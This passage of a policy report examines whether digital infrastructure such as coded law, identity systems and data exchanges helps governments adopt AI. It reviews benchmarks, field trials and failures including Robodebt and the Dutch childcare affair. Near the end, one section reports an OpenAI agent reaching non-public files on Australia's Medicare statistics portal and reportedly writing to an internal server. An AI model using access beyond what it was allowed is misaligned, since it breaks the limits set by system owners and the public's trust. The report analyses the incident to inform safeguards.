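The main argument for coding law in advance is that an agency can check the code before anyone's claim depends on it. Software can search for a household that falls under the heating allowance's income limit and still doesn't receive the 80, or prove that none exists. *DueList* (2026) uses Catala code for French family and housing benefits to test such tools. If a model reads the law afresh each time, the agency can only test a sample of cases. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o struggled to spot a contradiction in American tax law without expert guidance, while a logic program could detect it reliably.

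But code that people can check may still be wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests of rule-following and found errors in the coded rules. One tax program left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative number. In one case it calculated a $387 refund for someone who owed $703, and correcting the error changed 27 of 300 answers. Another program counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out her own exemption, but the two mistakes cancelled out, so the total of $4,000 was correct.

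Researchers had published these programs as answer keys, and the errors remained until an audit. The audit also shows why accuracy figures in this field need care. One widely used test deleted decimal points before marking answers, so $259,487.13 became almost $26 million. After Xiao and Cai fixed this, three models' scores each rose by more than 80 percentage points, although their answers had not changed.

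The argument against coding laws in advance is that AI models improve faster than a state can code its laws. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test by the tax software company Column Tax, models without a tax engine got fewer than a third of American federal returns right. By September 2026 the best agent in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* scored 78% on research-level questions about corporate tax, which are harder in many ways, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. But progress is uneven. *DeonticBench* (2026), which has 6,232 questions on tax, immigration, housing and airline baggage rules, found that frontier models were still weak on the hardest ones and that more reasoning did not consistently help.

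Models can also write code on demand. OpenAI's o3 got 56 of Jurayj and colleagues' 100 cases right when it answered directly, but 75 when it turned both the law and the facts into a program and ran it. GPT-5 did worse this way, dropping from 76 correct answers to 53, mainly because 34 of its programs produced no usable answer. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) adds a step in which a model checks the code against the regulation before another part of the system applies it.

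Whether models replace coded law depends on who approves the code they write, and when. If a model drafts the heating rule once and a lawyer settles what "household" means before the agency uses the code, the state still gets machine-readable law, for less money. If the model writes a new program for each claim, every family can see how the program reached their result, but the model may define "household" differently for two neighbours. Approved code is therefore still safer for decisions that no official reviews, though models have much reduced the need to start coding laws early.

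Agencies can combine the approaches. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve each case both directly and with coded rules, and accepted an answer only if the two matched. This method answered 47 cases, all correctly, and left the other 53 for a person. With so small a sample, the true error rate for accepted answers could still be as high as about 6%.

### Has coded law made any state faster?

No published evidence shows that a state adopted AI sooner because its law was already coded. None of the experiments followed an agency over time, and the countries with the best-known national programmes were not consistently early adopters. Of France, New Zealand, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, only France is among the seven countries that the OECD counts as using AI in all four areas of government. The French tax authority's best-known AI system looks for undeclared swimming pools in aerial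 photographs, which doesn't require coded tax law.

Ukraine and Albania launched service agents without publishing their laws as code, at least partly because their agents mostly fetch documents. Issuing a residence certificate requires a record of where someone lives, while deciding a housing benefit requires rules about rent, income and family. Coded law may matter when agents start making eligibility decisions, but too few do so yet to test this. Almost every benefit agency has some rules coded in its own software, though no American agency publishes its eligibility code, according to Digital Government Hub. A fair comparison would therefore have to separate agencies whose AI tools can use those rules from agencies whose rules are inaccessible in a legacy system.

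For some services, coded law may even delay the use of AI, as good infrastructure seems to have done in Estonia. A Dutch homeowner can find out whether an alarm system needs a permit by answering a few questions, with decision tables producing the result. A chatbot might make the questions easier to understand, but the planning office can already answer without one.

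## Trials of identity systems, targeting models and AI assistants

The experiments on coded law mostly used invented cases. Governments have also tested identity systems, targeting models and AI assistants on real payments and staff, sometimes drawing lots to decide who gets the new system first. This helps with the common-cause problem, because if chance alone decides which districts under one government get a system early, neither wealth nor good administration can explain why payments improve sooner there.

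### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh pays rural households for manual work under a national job scheme and pays pensions to people who are old, widowed or disabled. Some local officials used to keep part of the money. An official might report that a worker had earned 150 rupees when they had earned 100, pay them 90 and keep 60.

The state introduced a bank card that stored the holder's fingerprints. To collect a payment, the holder inserted the card into a device and scanned one of ten fingers, which the device selected at random. If the scan matched the stored fingerprint, a locally hired agent paid the cash and the device printed a receipt.

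Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, worked with the government of Andhra Pradesh to randomize the order in which subdistricts switched to biometric payment cards. They compared 112 subdistricts that switched early with 45 that switched more than two years later, in an area of about 19 million people. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early group used the cards. The comparison included everyone in both groups, whether or not they were paid by card, so the results measure the effect of a government's decision to build such a system, including the delays in carrying it out.

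Workers received their wages six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Households' earnings from the job scheme rose by 24%, while government spending on it did not change. Leakage of wages fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, which implies a drop from about 31% to 18%. Leakage of pensions fell by 47%, from a much lower level. The share of households that got work rose from 42% to about 49%, probably because officials found it harder to claim wages for work that nobody had done. The researchers found no evidence that poorer or more vulnerable groups lost out.

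The new payment agents seem to have sped up payments, and the cards seem to have reduced leakage. In villages that switched, people without cards also got their money sooner, but leakage fell only among people who had cards. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the lottery did not decide who had a card.

Since both groups had the same state government, the trial is good evidence that identity and payment systems can themselves improve state capacity. They may do less under a weaker administration. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. Still, the banks first responsible for the trial districts had made very little progress by late 2009, and the state had to replace them with banks that had succeeded elsewhere. The cards involved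 no AI, so the trial can't show whether infrastructure speeds up AI adoption.

### Compulsory fingerprints in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, in eastern India, added identity checks to its subsidised food rations in two steps, as most Indian states did on the national government's instructions. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* describes the first step, in which the state put electronic machines in ration shops. People had to link an Aadhaar number to their ration account and scan a finger to collect food. In the second step, the state used the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, then deducted that amount from its next delivery.

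*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used a lottery across 132 subdistricts, covering 15 million beneficiaries, to study fingerprint checks. The checks alone did not reduce leakage. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10% less food by value.

Leakage did fall after the second step, but so did the rations people received. Dealers who had already sold grain illegally had less in stock than the records showed, and many passed the shortage on to customers. Over the whole reform, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The evidence on the second step is somewhat weaker because it comes from the timing of the change, not the lottery.

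In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary said the state would cancel every ration card not linked to Aadhaar, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. A girl died after the state cancelled her family's card for this reason, although officials disputed that she died of hunger.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised food |
| Who hands it over | New agents hired in the village | The same ration dealers as before |
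| People without a working identity | Agents paid them by hand | Lost some or all of their food in many cases |
| Leakage | Fell by 41% for wages and 47% for pensions | Did not fall until the state deducted missing grain |
| Wrongful exclusion | No evidence of an increase | 1.5 to 2 million people at some point |

The two states differed most in how they treated people whose identity check failed. Andhra Pradesh let agents pay them in cash using a paper list, which must have let some fraud continue but kept payments going. Jharkhand made the check a condition of getting food.

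The kinds of theft also differed. In Andhra Pradesh, once the cards arrived, an official could no longer claim wages in someone else's name without that person's fingerprint. In Jharkhand, even after a customer scanned a finger, the dealer could still hand over four kilograms of rice and record five.

A service agent that needs a confirmed identity would shut out people who cannot prove who they are, as happened in Jharkhand. If 2% of the 60,000 families claiming parental benefit in the earlier example could not log in, 1,200 would get nothing unless the agency kept a clerk to handle their claims. A widely used digital identity therefore makes AI safer only if people can also claim without it.

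### Phone data instead of a registry in Togo

Togo's Novissi cash-transfer programme is the best-documented case of a government using machine learning in place of missing infrastructure. In the spring of 2020, as lockdown stopped many people from working, Togo wanted to send cash to the poor but had no social registry, a database of households and their incomes. Its last census, from 2011, did not record poverty.

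Novissi started without machine learning. From April 2020 people signed up on their phones, and the government paid those whose entry in the voter registry showed an informal job and an address in certain areas, at first around the capital. Officials had updated that registry in late 2019. When the government wanted to extend the payments to poorer rural areas, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, helped it choose recipients in two stages:

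1. A model estimated the wealth of small areas from satellite images, and the government chose the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units.
2. The researchers surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a second model to predict the answers from phone records. They then used it to rank the other users in those cantons.

The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen cantons, so the researchers measured what share of the poorest 29% each method would have reached. They also used an earlier household survey to simulate a nationwide programme.

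| Method | Share of the poorest reached, rural programme | Share of the poorest reached, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 22% | 24% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Hypothetical registry, simple index of possessions | 30% | 54% |
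| Hypothetical registry, best formula | No data | 63% |

Out of every 1,000 very poor people in the rural programme, the phone model would have reached 470 and the best geographic method 390. A good registry would probably have reached more. In the nationwide simulation, the phone model wrongly left out 9% to 35% more poor people than methods that need a registry. But the 63% overstates how well a registry would perform, because it assumes a formula fitted perfectly to current data, and such formulas become less accurate every year.

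The rural results also depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. Aiken and colleagues could not measure spending by phone, so they estimated poverty with a formula that explains about 48% of the variation in households' consumption. They trained the phone model to predict the same formula's estimates.

The phone model also lost accuracy quickly. When the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%. That would reduce 47% to 40–42%, hardly better than paying everyone in the poorest prefectures. A government that kept using the method would have to pay for new surveys regularly, much as it would have to keep a registry up to date.

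Machine learning replaced one missing registry, but Togo's programme still relied on a recent voter registry, mobile money to deliver the payments, and records from two phone companies. It could not pay people without access to a phone. The voter registry allowed the government to start paying people in April, months before the rural model was ready. Togo's experience supports the substitutes theory for scoring systems, but not the stronger idea that AI lets a state do without digital infrastructure.

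Novissi has ended, and later studies suggest that phone data can help a government decide whom to pay but not measure whether the payments helped. Aiken, Blumenstock and others tested phone data in an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan and found that it identified the poorest households almost as accurately as surveys of consumption and wealth. In a randomised trial of Novissi itself, surveys showed that the payments improved food security and mental health, but a model using phone data did not detect the gains. Togo, which had lacked a national biometric identity system, passed a law to create one in September 2020.

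### Trials of Copilot in British departments

British departments have published several trials of AI assistants for staff. The largest is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which gave Microsoft's assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. In a survey, users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. About 7,100 people responded, and those who liked the tool were probably more likely to do so. The experiment also had no comparison group, though the government's statement to the UK Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025), called its methodology "robust".

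The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The estimate was about 11 minutes without adjusting for people's interest in AI. The department gave licences to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, and none to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres, so the two groups may differ in ways the survey missed.

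The size of the saving is also doubtful. The 19 minutes is an average of the estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. By these estimates, someone who did all eight every day would save about 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most cautious of the three. The department gave about 30% of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff and asked all users to keep a task diary, which 32% did. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. They found small time savings on most tasks, extra work on scheduling and making images, and no evidence that productivity improved.

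Technical staff reported larger gains, saving an average of 56 minutes a day in a trial of coding assistants with more than 1,000 specialists in 50 departments and agencies (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment at Ireland's central bank that measured speed and quality directly instead of relying on staff estimates of time saved. On a document task, participants who used generative AI finished 34% faster than a control group, and their answers scored 17% higher. On a data analysis task, they were no faster and their work scored 12% lower. An average time saving across all office work can therefore hide tasks on which an AI assistant lowers the quality of officials' work.

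### Assistants for people who handle benefit claims

Benefit work is closer to the decisions that linked records should improve. Nava, a company that builds digital services for American governments, ran a randomised trial of a chatbot with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They answered difficult, realistic questions about benefit rules, and those without the chatbot got 49% right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40% with the chatbot, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. If that is a relative increase, caseworkers with the chatbot got about 69% right.

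The chatbot needed benefit rules but no client records. Use declined during a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers, so a useful tool that needs no infrastructure can still fail to spread. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes another Californian tool that does depend on records. This agent searches an organisation's databases and benefit systems to fill in application forms, which a caseworker then corrects and approves. Nava's randomised trial tested only the chatbot.

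Colorado's trial is the most informative about infrastructure. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an assistant for officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. The assistant read the claim, suggested topics and drafted the questions. The researchers trained it on past Colorado claims and ran it on the state's own secure system, so it had access to real records.

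Eight Colorado officials worked through 200 past claims, switching from week to week between using the assistant and working alone, and produced 788 sets of questions. Quality reviewers compared the sets without knowing who or what had written them. The assistant saved an average of four seconds per claim, indistinguishable from zero, and did not measurably improve quality. All eight officials nonetheless rated it useful, so Colorado would have concluded that the tool worked if it had only asked them, as most of the Copilot evaluators did.

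Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those officials had originally sent in 54% of cases, and preferred the originals in 31%. They also preferred the questions that officials wrote in the trial without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Both groups in the trial saw all the relevant information on one screen, which officials could not do in their normal work. They also had no backlog, may have been more skilled than average, and knew that someone would check their work. Any of these could explain the improvement without AI. Bringing the records together may have improved quality as much as AI would have, in which case much of the benefit of an AI project would come from better infrastructure.

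The assistant ran on a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the claims could not leave the state's system. Current models would probably write better questions. Two officials said the assistant often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the work they did with it. AI may therefore help weaker officials more than strong ones.

| Trial | Comparison | Main result | Records the AI could use |
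|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, Copilot | None | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' own estimates | Files the user could already open |
| Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot | Staff without licences, not random | 19 minutes a day saved | Files the user could already open |
| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | Mostly users' own estimates | Small savings, no evidence of higher productivity | Files the user could already open |
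| Nava, chatbot for caseworkers | Random | Accuracy up by 40% | Benefit rules, no client records |
| Magesh and colleagues, unemployment claims | Random | No gain in speed or quality | The whole claim, which the control group also saw |

None of the gains in these trials depended on records linked across agencies. Copilot searches only what its user can open, so how well a department organises its own files matters more than a national data exchange. The Department for Work and Pensions found that Copilot saved staff the most time when they searched for information, but it saved nearly as much on writing emails, which needs far fewer records. In April 2025 the department gave all staff a free version of Copilot that cannot read departmental files. The evaluation covered only the licensed version, which can read them, so it did not measure how much that access adds compared with the free version.

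### Testing infrastructure and AI together

None of these trials varied infrastructure and AI together. The Indian trials changed the infrastructure without adding AI, and the trials of assistants added AI without changing the infrastructure. Togo's researchers could only simulate a registry. To tell whether the two are complements or substitutes, a trial needs four groups: offices with a data exchange, offices with an AI tool, offices with both and offices with neither. The share of claims decided correctly can then be written as

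*y* = *a* + *b* × exchange + *c* × AI + *d* × (exchange × AI)

where "exchange" and "AI" are 1 if an office has the system and 0 if it does not. The coefficient *d* is the extra gain from AI in offices that also have the exchange. These invented results show how to read it:

| | Neither | Exchange only | AI only | Both | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 88% | 92% | 91% | 97% | +2 points |
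| Substitutes | 88% | 92% | 94% | 95% | −3 points |

In the first row, AI adds three points without the exchange and five with it. In the second, it adds six without the exchange and three with it.

A government that is connecting its regions to a data exchange could run this trial at little extra cost, because it can't connect them all at once. It would choose the order of the regions by lottery, as Andhra Pradesh did, and give the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the offices in every region. Germany, which was still linking its registries in 2025, would be a good place for the trial. The lottery would also prevent the bias that arises because well-run agencies tend to join an exchange first.

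The trial would have to be large. If 160 districts were split evenly among the four groups and results typically varied by five points from one district to another, the trial could reliably detect an AI effect of about 2.2 points, but it could reliably detect *d* only if *d* were about 4.4 points or more. Comparing offices within the same district would help, because whatever makes one district better than another affects both kinds of office there.

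The earlier trials also suggest that officials without AI should see the same joined-up case file as those with it, so that the benefit of a better screen isn't counted as an effect of the AI. People whose records or identity checks fail need a manual route, as in Andhra Pradesh. To measure speed as well as accuracy, the government could offer the tool to every office in some regions and record when each office starts to use it for real claims.

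The tool would also change during the trial. The gap between early and late subdistricts in Andhra Pradesh was more than two years, and if a trial kept the same AI model for that long, its results would be out of date when published. If the government updated the tool in all offices at once and estimated *d* every few months, it could see whether the advantage of connected regions grows or shrinks as models improve.

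## What audits, inquiries and incident reports say about safety

Trials last for months and mostly measure average effects. Courts, journalists and official inquiries uncovered the worst harm from government automation years after the systems launched. Some of these systems used no AI, but most ran on the kind of linked records that AI systems will use. Their history suggests that the three layers prevent some factual errors but let a wrong rule affect far more people.

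### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, had for years compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. To review a mismatch, an official read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, so they picked the files most likely to show an overpayment. In 2015 the cabinet approved a plan to review 866,857 mismatches from three past years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

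A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, explains that the agency achieved the speed by having software compare the records, send the letters and calculate the debts, with as little contact with officials as possible. From September 2016 the software sent 20,000 letters a week.

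The software's rule was unlawful. A person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. If the person did not explain the mismatch, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

Suppose a benefit pays 500 a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above 100. A woman works for 13 fortnights at 1,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims 500 for each of the next 13, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports 13,000 for the year, and the software turns this into 500 in every fortnight. With *k* fortnights on benefit, average earnings *m*, an allowance *f* and a reduction rate *r*, the false debt is

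*k* × *r* × (*m* − *f*) = 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 2,600

Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to 2,860.

Every record in this example is correct. A modern data exchange layer would have delivered the employer's figure sooner and with a valid signature, but the debt would still have been false. The link to the tax office let the agency apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

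Joel Townsend, who directs the law clinics at Monash University, points out in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* that the scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients. They had to disprove a debt by finding payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

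Some errors did come from bad links between records. When the software failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice. A company registry with one number per employer would have prevented that mistake, but not the averaging.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention the warning. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that people owed the money. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method until November 2019, when it was settling a court case. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

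### What Australia has changed since

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people the Royal Commission had referred. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, and those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

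Better infrastructure has removed much of the reason for averaging. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay staff, and the benefits agency uses those figures to fill in people's income reports. The woman in the example would have a pay record for every fortnight, so the mismatch would not arise.

Legal protection has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, a body with the power to audit such systems, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The government promised to consider the framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Three years after the inquiry, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*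 reported that the Attorney-General would lead the work. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) listed it that day as still before parliament.

The Commission's call to publish the rules is in effect a safety argument for machine-readable law. If the department had published a line of code that divided annual income by 26, a welfare lawyer could have quickly checked it against the statute. Instead, recipients got debt notices that did not explain the calculation.

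### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Better data could fix part of the problem in Australia, where the data were crude. But the Dutch tax authority ruined thousands of families even though the Netherlands had far better shared systems, with base registries, a personal number for every resident and a widely used government login.

The authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it chose which claims officials should review using a scoring system that learned from past cases. One of the system's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that officials got no explanation of why the model had flagged a claim. When an official found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could mean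 tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority's benefits office still held dual-nationality records on about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. A well-connected population registry made such information easy to obtain and hard to delete. The regulator called the use of nationality discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

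The scoring system affected which parents were checked, but it explains only part of the harm. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected one childcare agency of fraud. The all-or-nothing repayments came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. A parliamentary committee described the result as unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

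The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. Repayments must now be proportionate to the mistake. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a separate system that combined records from several agencies to look for fraud, because people could not find out how it worked. The government has since opened a public algorithm register, which has more than 1,300 entries by the OECD's count.

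### Wrong matches in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana's Samagra Vedika system combined records from many departments to build a profile of each household. The databases had no common number the software could rely on, so it compared details such as names and addresses to decide whether two records belonged to the same person.

An Al Jazeera investigation (2024) reported that the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow, lost its subsidised food because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards, partly on the basis of such matches and often without warning. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations on the ground. Of the first 205,734 applications that officials re-examined, 15,471, or 7.5%, came from eligible households. The rate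 for all cancelled cards could be higher or lower, since only some people applied for a new check.

If matching software wrongly links one household in 200 to someone else's car, a state with 8 million ration cards will wrongly flag 40,000 of them. A reliable personal number in every database would prevent most of these errors, so Telangana's failure is evidence for building digital identity and base registries properly. But an identity requirement can also exclude people, as it did in Jharkhand, unless those who fail the check can still claim.

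### Denmark's fraud models

Denmark has the personal numbers that Telangana lacked, and the dispute there is about how the state uses accurately linked records. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits, uses up to 60 models to find possible fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). The models draw on linked registers covering millions of people. One estimates whether claimants who say they are single live with a partner, using signs such as unusual housing arrangements. Another is used to find people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

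Amnesty argued that the system discriminates against migrants and people with unconventional families, and that it probably amounts to the "social scoring" that the EU's AI Act bans. The agency rejected that assessment and said it had a legal basis for collecting and merging the data. Officials investigate flagged cases before deciding them. Amnesty received redacted documents but not full access to the code and data, so its report covers the models' inputs but not their error rates.

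Even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose one million people receive a benefit and 1% of them get too much. A model that catches 60% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else produces 6,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones, so about one flag in nine is right. If officials check quietly before they act, the 49,500 people wrongly flagged may never notice. If an agency with the same infrastructure and model stops payments first, or asks each person for proof, 49,500 honest people lose payments or have to prove their claims.

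### When a shared system fails

Shared systems also create common points of failure. On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at a government data centre in the South Korean city of Daejeon. The authorities first counted 647 systems out of service and later 709. The affected systems included the mobile identity app, the main portal for government documents and the post office's banking service. Recovery took weeks, and much longer for some systems. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store with 858 terabytes of officials' working files and no backup elsewhere.

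South Korea came first in the UN's 2026 e-government ranking and in the 2025 edition of the OECD's digital government index. Neither ranking measures how much a country loses if one building burns. A service agent that needs a login, a data exchange and a registry at the same time is especially exposed to outages. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent is unavailable for about 26 hours a year, but the failures in Daejeon were not independent.

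Design can limit the damage. X-Road has no central machine that handles the data, so if a fire hit one agency, the others could still exchange records. Estonia also keeps copies of critical databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. But its identity cards relied on chips from one supplier. In 2017 researchers discovered that the chips in some 750,000 cards, held by more than half the population, had generated the secret primes behind their RSA keys in a predictable way. For a few months, an attacker with enough computing power could have forged a cardholder's signature. Estonia found no sign that anyone had done so, and it recovered quickly by suspending the cards' certificates that November and letting people update them online.

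### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The failures above came from governments' own systems, but an incident in June 2026 involved an outside AI agent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model researching Australian health costs reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it a hack. The portal is meant to give anyone public statistics without logging in.

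OpenAI and the Australian government both found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays on the government's side too. The government has since proposed an AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

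Unlike an anonymous web portal, the data exchange layer X-Road would have rejected a request from software that was not acting for a registered member, leaving the agent with nothing to explore. On this evidence, governments have more reason to build authenticated channels when AI agents browse their websites. But authentication only helps if the state can tell what an agent is allowed to do. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink and Medicare, said that month that Australia lacks the "plumbing necessary for agentic identity", according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). He also asked who would be liable if a citizen set up an agent without proper limits.

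| Case | What went wrong | Effect of stronger layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful rule; annual income data | Pay-by-pay data and published rules would have helped; faster exchange alone would not |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality as a risk indicator; harsh repayments | Little, since the layers were already strong |
| Telangana | Records of different people matched | Would have prevented most wrong matches |
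| Denmark | Disputed choice of risk signs | None; strong links make the models possible |
| South Korean fire | Many systems in one building, no backup for G-Drive | Depends on whether the layers are centralised |
| Medicare portal | Agent reached non-public areas of a public site | Authenticated access would probably have stopped it |

### Logs, reviewers and appeals

Estonians can log in to a "data tracker" and see which agencies have looked up their records in participating registries. This protects them well against officials who snoop, because they know whether there was any reason for a search, but much less well against a bad rule. With such a log, a Robodebt victim would have seen the benefits agency fetch an income figure from the tax office, which looks routine. To catch the error, she would also have needed to see the calculation.

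How well human review works depends on what reviewers can see and how many cases they have to handle. The Dutch officials could see that a claim had been flagged but not why, which encouraged them to look for something wrong. Robodebt removed reviewers because they were the main cost, and the department later had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer confused people. Benefit agencies that buy AI to save staff time will also be tempted to remove reviewers, and as each check gets cheaper, each remaining reviewer will have more people to deal with.

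Testing a model before it decides anything looks more promising. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications officials should investigate, and tried hard to make it fair. The developers corrected a bias against migrants, but a 2023 pilot revealed new biases against women and Dutch nationals. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding problems. The city dropped it, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. A ranking of governments by speed would not count this work.

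Appeals correct only the cases of people who appeal. If a rule produces 100,000 false debts, 2,000 people appeal and 1,500 win, then 98.5% of the false debts remain unless the agency also changes the rule. Robodebt came close to this pattern. First-level tribunal rulings went unpublished, so lawyers could not easily see that the same argument kept succeeding, and the Royal Commission recommended publishing those with wider significance. The Dutch courts failed differently, by backing the harsh reading of the law for years. An appeals process also needs judges who are willing to rule against the state.

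Data exchange could make appeals much more powerful. Once an agency accepts that a rule is wrong, it can use linked records to find everyone affected and refund them without waiting for claims. Robodebt's refunds reached 381,000 people, most of whom had never sued. No court ordered the refunds one by one; the government decided to reverse the whole group of debts. Linked data can spread a correction as widely as a mistake, but someone has to decide to make the correction, while the mistake spreads automatically.

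### Do states with strong layers have stronger safeguards?

Only a minority of governments have made safeguards compulsory. Of 36 OECD members, 14 require a risk assessment before launch, 11 audit systems afterwards, 12 have internal review committees and 6 have an open register of algorithms. Only 10 have measured the impact of any AI system, so most cannot say how often their systems are wrong.

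The OECD's country tables allow two comparisons of safeguards with infrastructure. One uses the fifteen countries that report tools for integrating data and making systems work together to support AI, which is the closest match to a data exchange layer. The other uses the top eight countries on the OECD's digital government index, a broader measure of digital strength.

| Safeguard | 15 countries with data integration tools | Other 21 | Top 8 on digital government index | Other 28 |
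|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before launch | 6 (40%) | 8 (38%) | 5 (63%) | 9 (32%) |
| Internal review committee | 4 (27%) | 8 (38%) | 5 (63%) | 7 (25%) |
| Audit after launch | 4 (27%) | 7 (33%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (21%) |
| Open algorithm register | 3 (20%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (11%) |

Countries with data integration tools are no better protected than the others, so connecting registries does not seem to bring safeguards with it. Countries at the top of the index are better protected. If audits were spread at random, five or more of the top eight would have them only about 4% of the time. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the index awards points for oversight bodies and transparency. The pattern also fits the common-cause theory.

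Denmark, Finland and Sweden, all highly digital, report no compulsory risk assessment, review committee or audit. Estonia has the first two but does not audit after launch. These answers come from the governments themselves and can conflict. Denmark, for example, also reports a public body that carries out internal audits of AI. The answers describe the position at the end of 2024, before most of the EU's AI Act applied.

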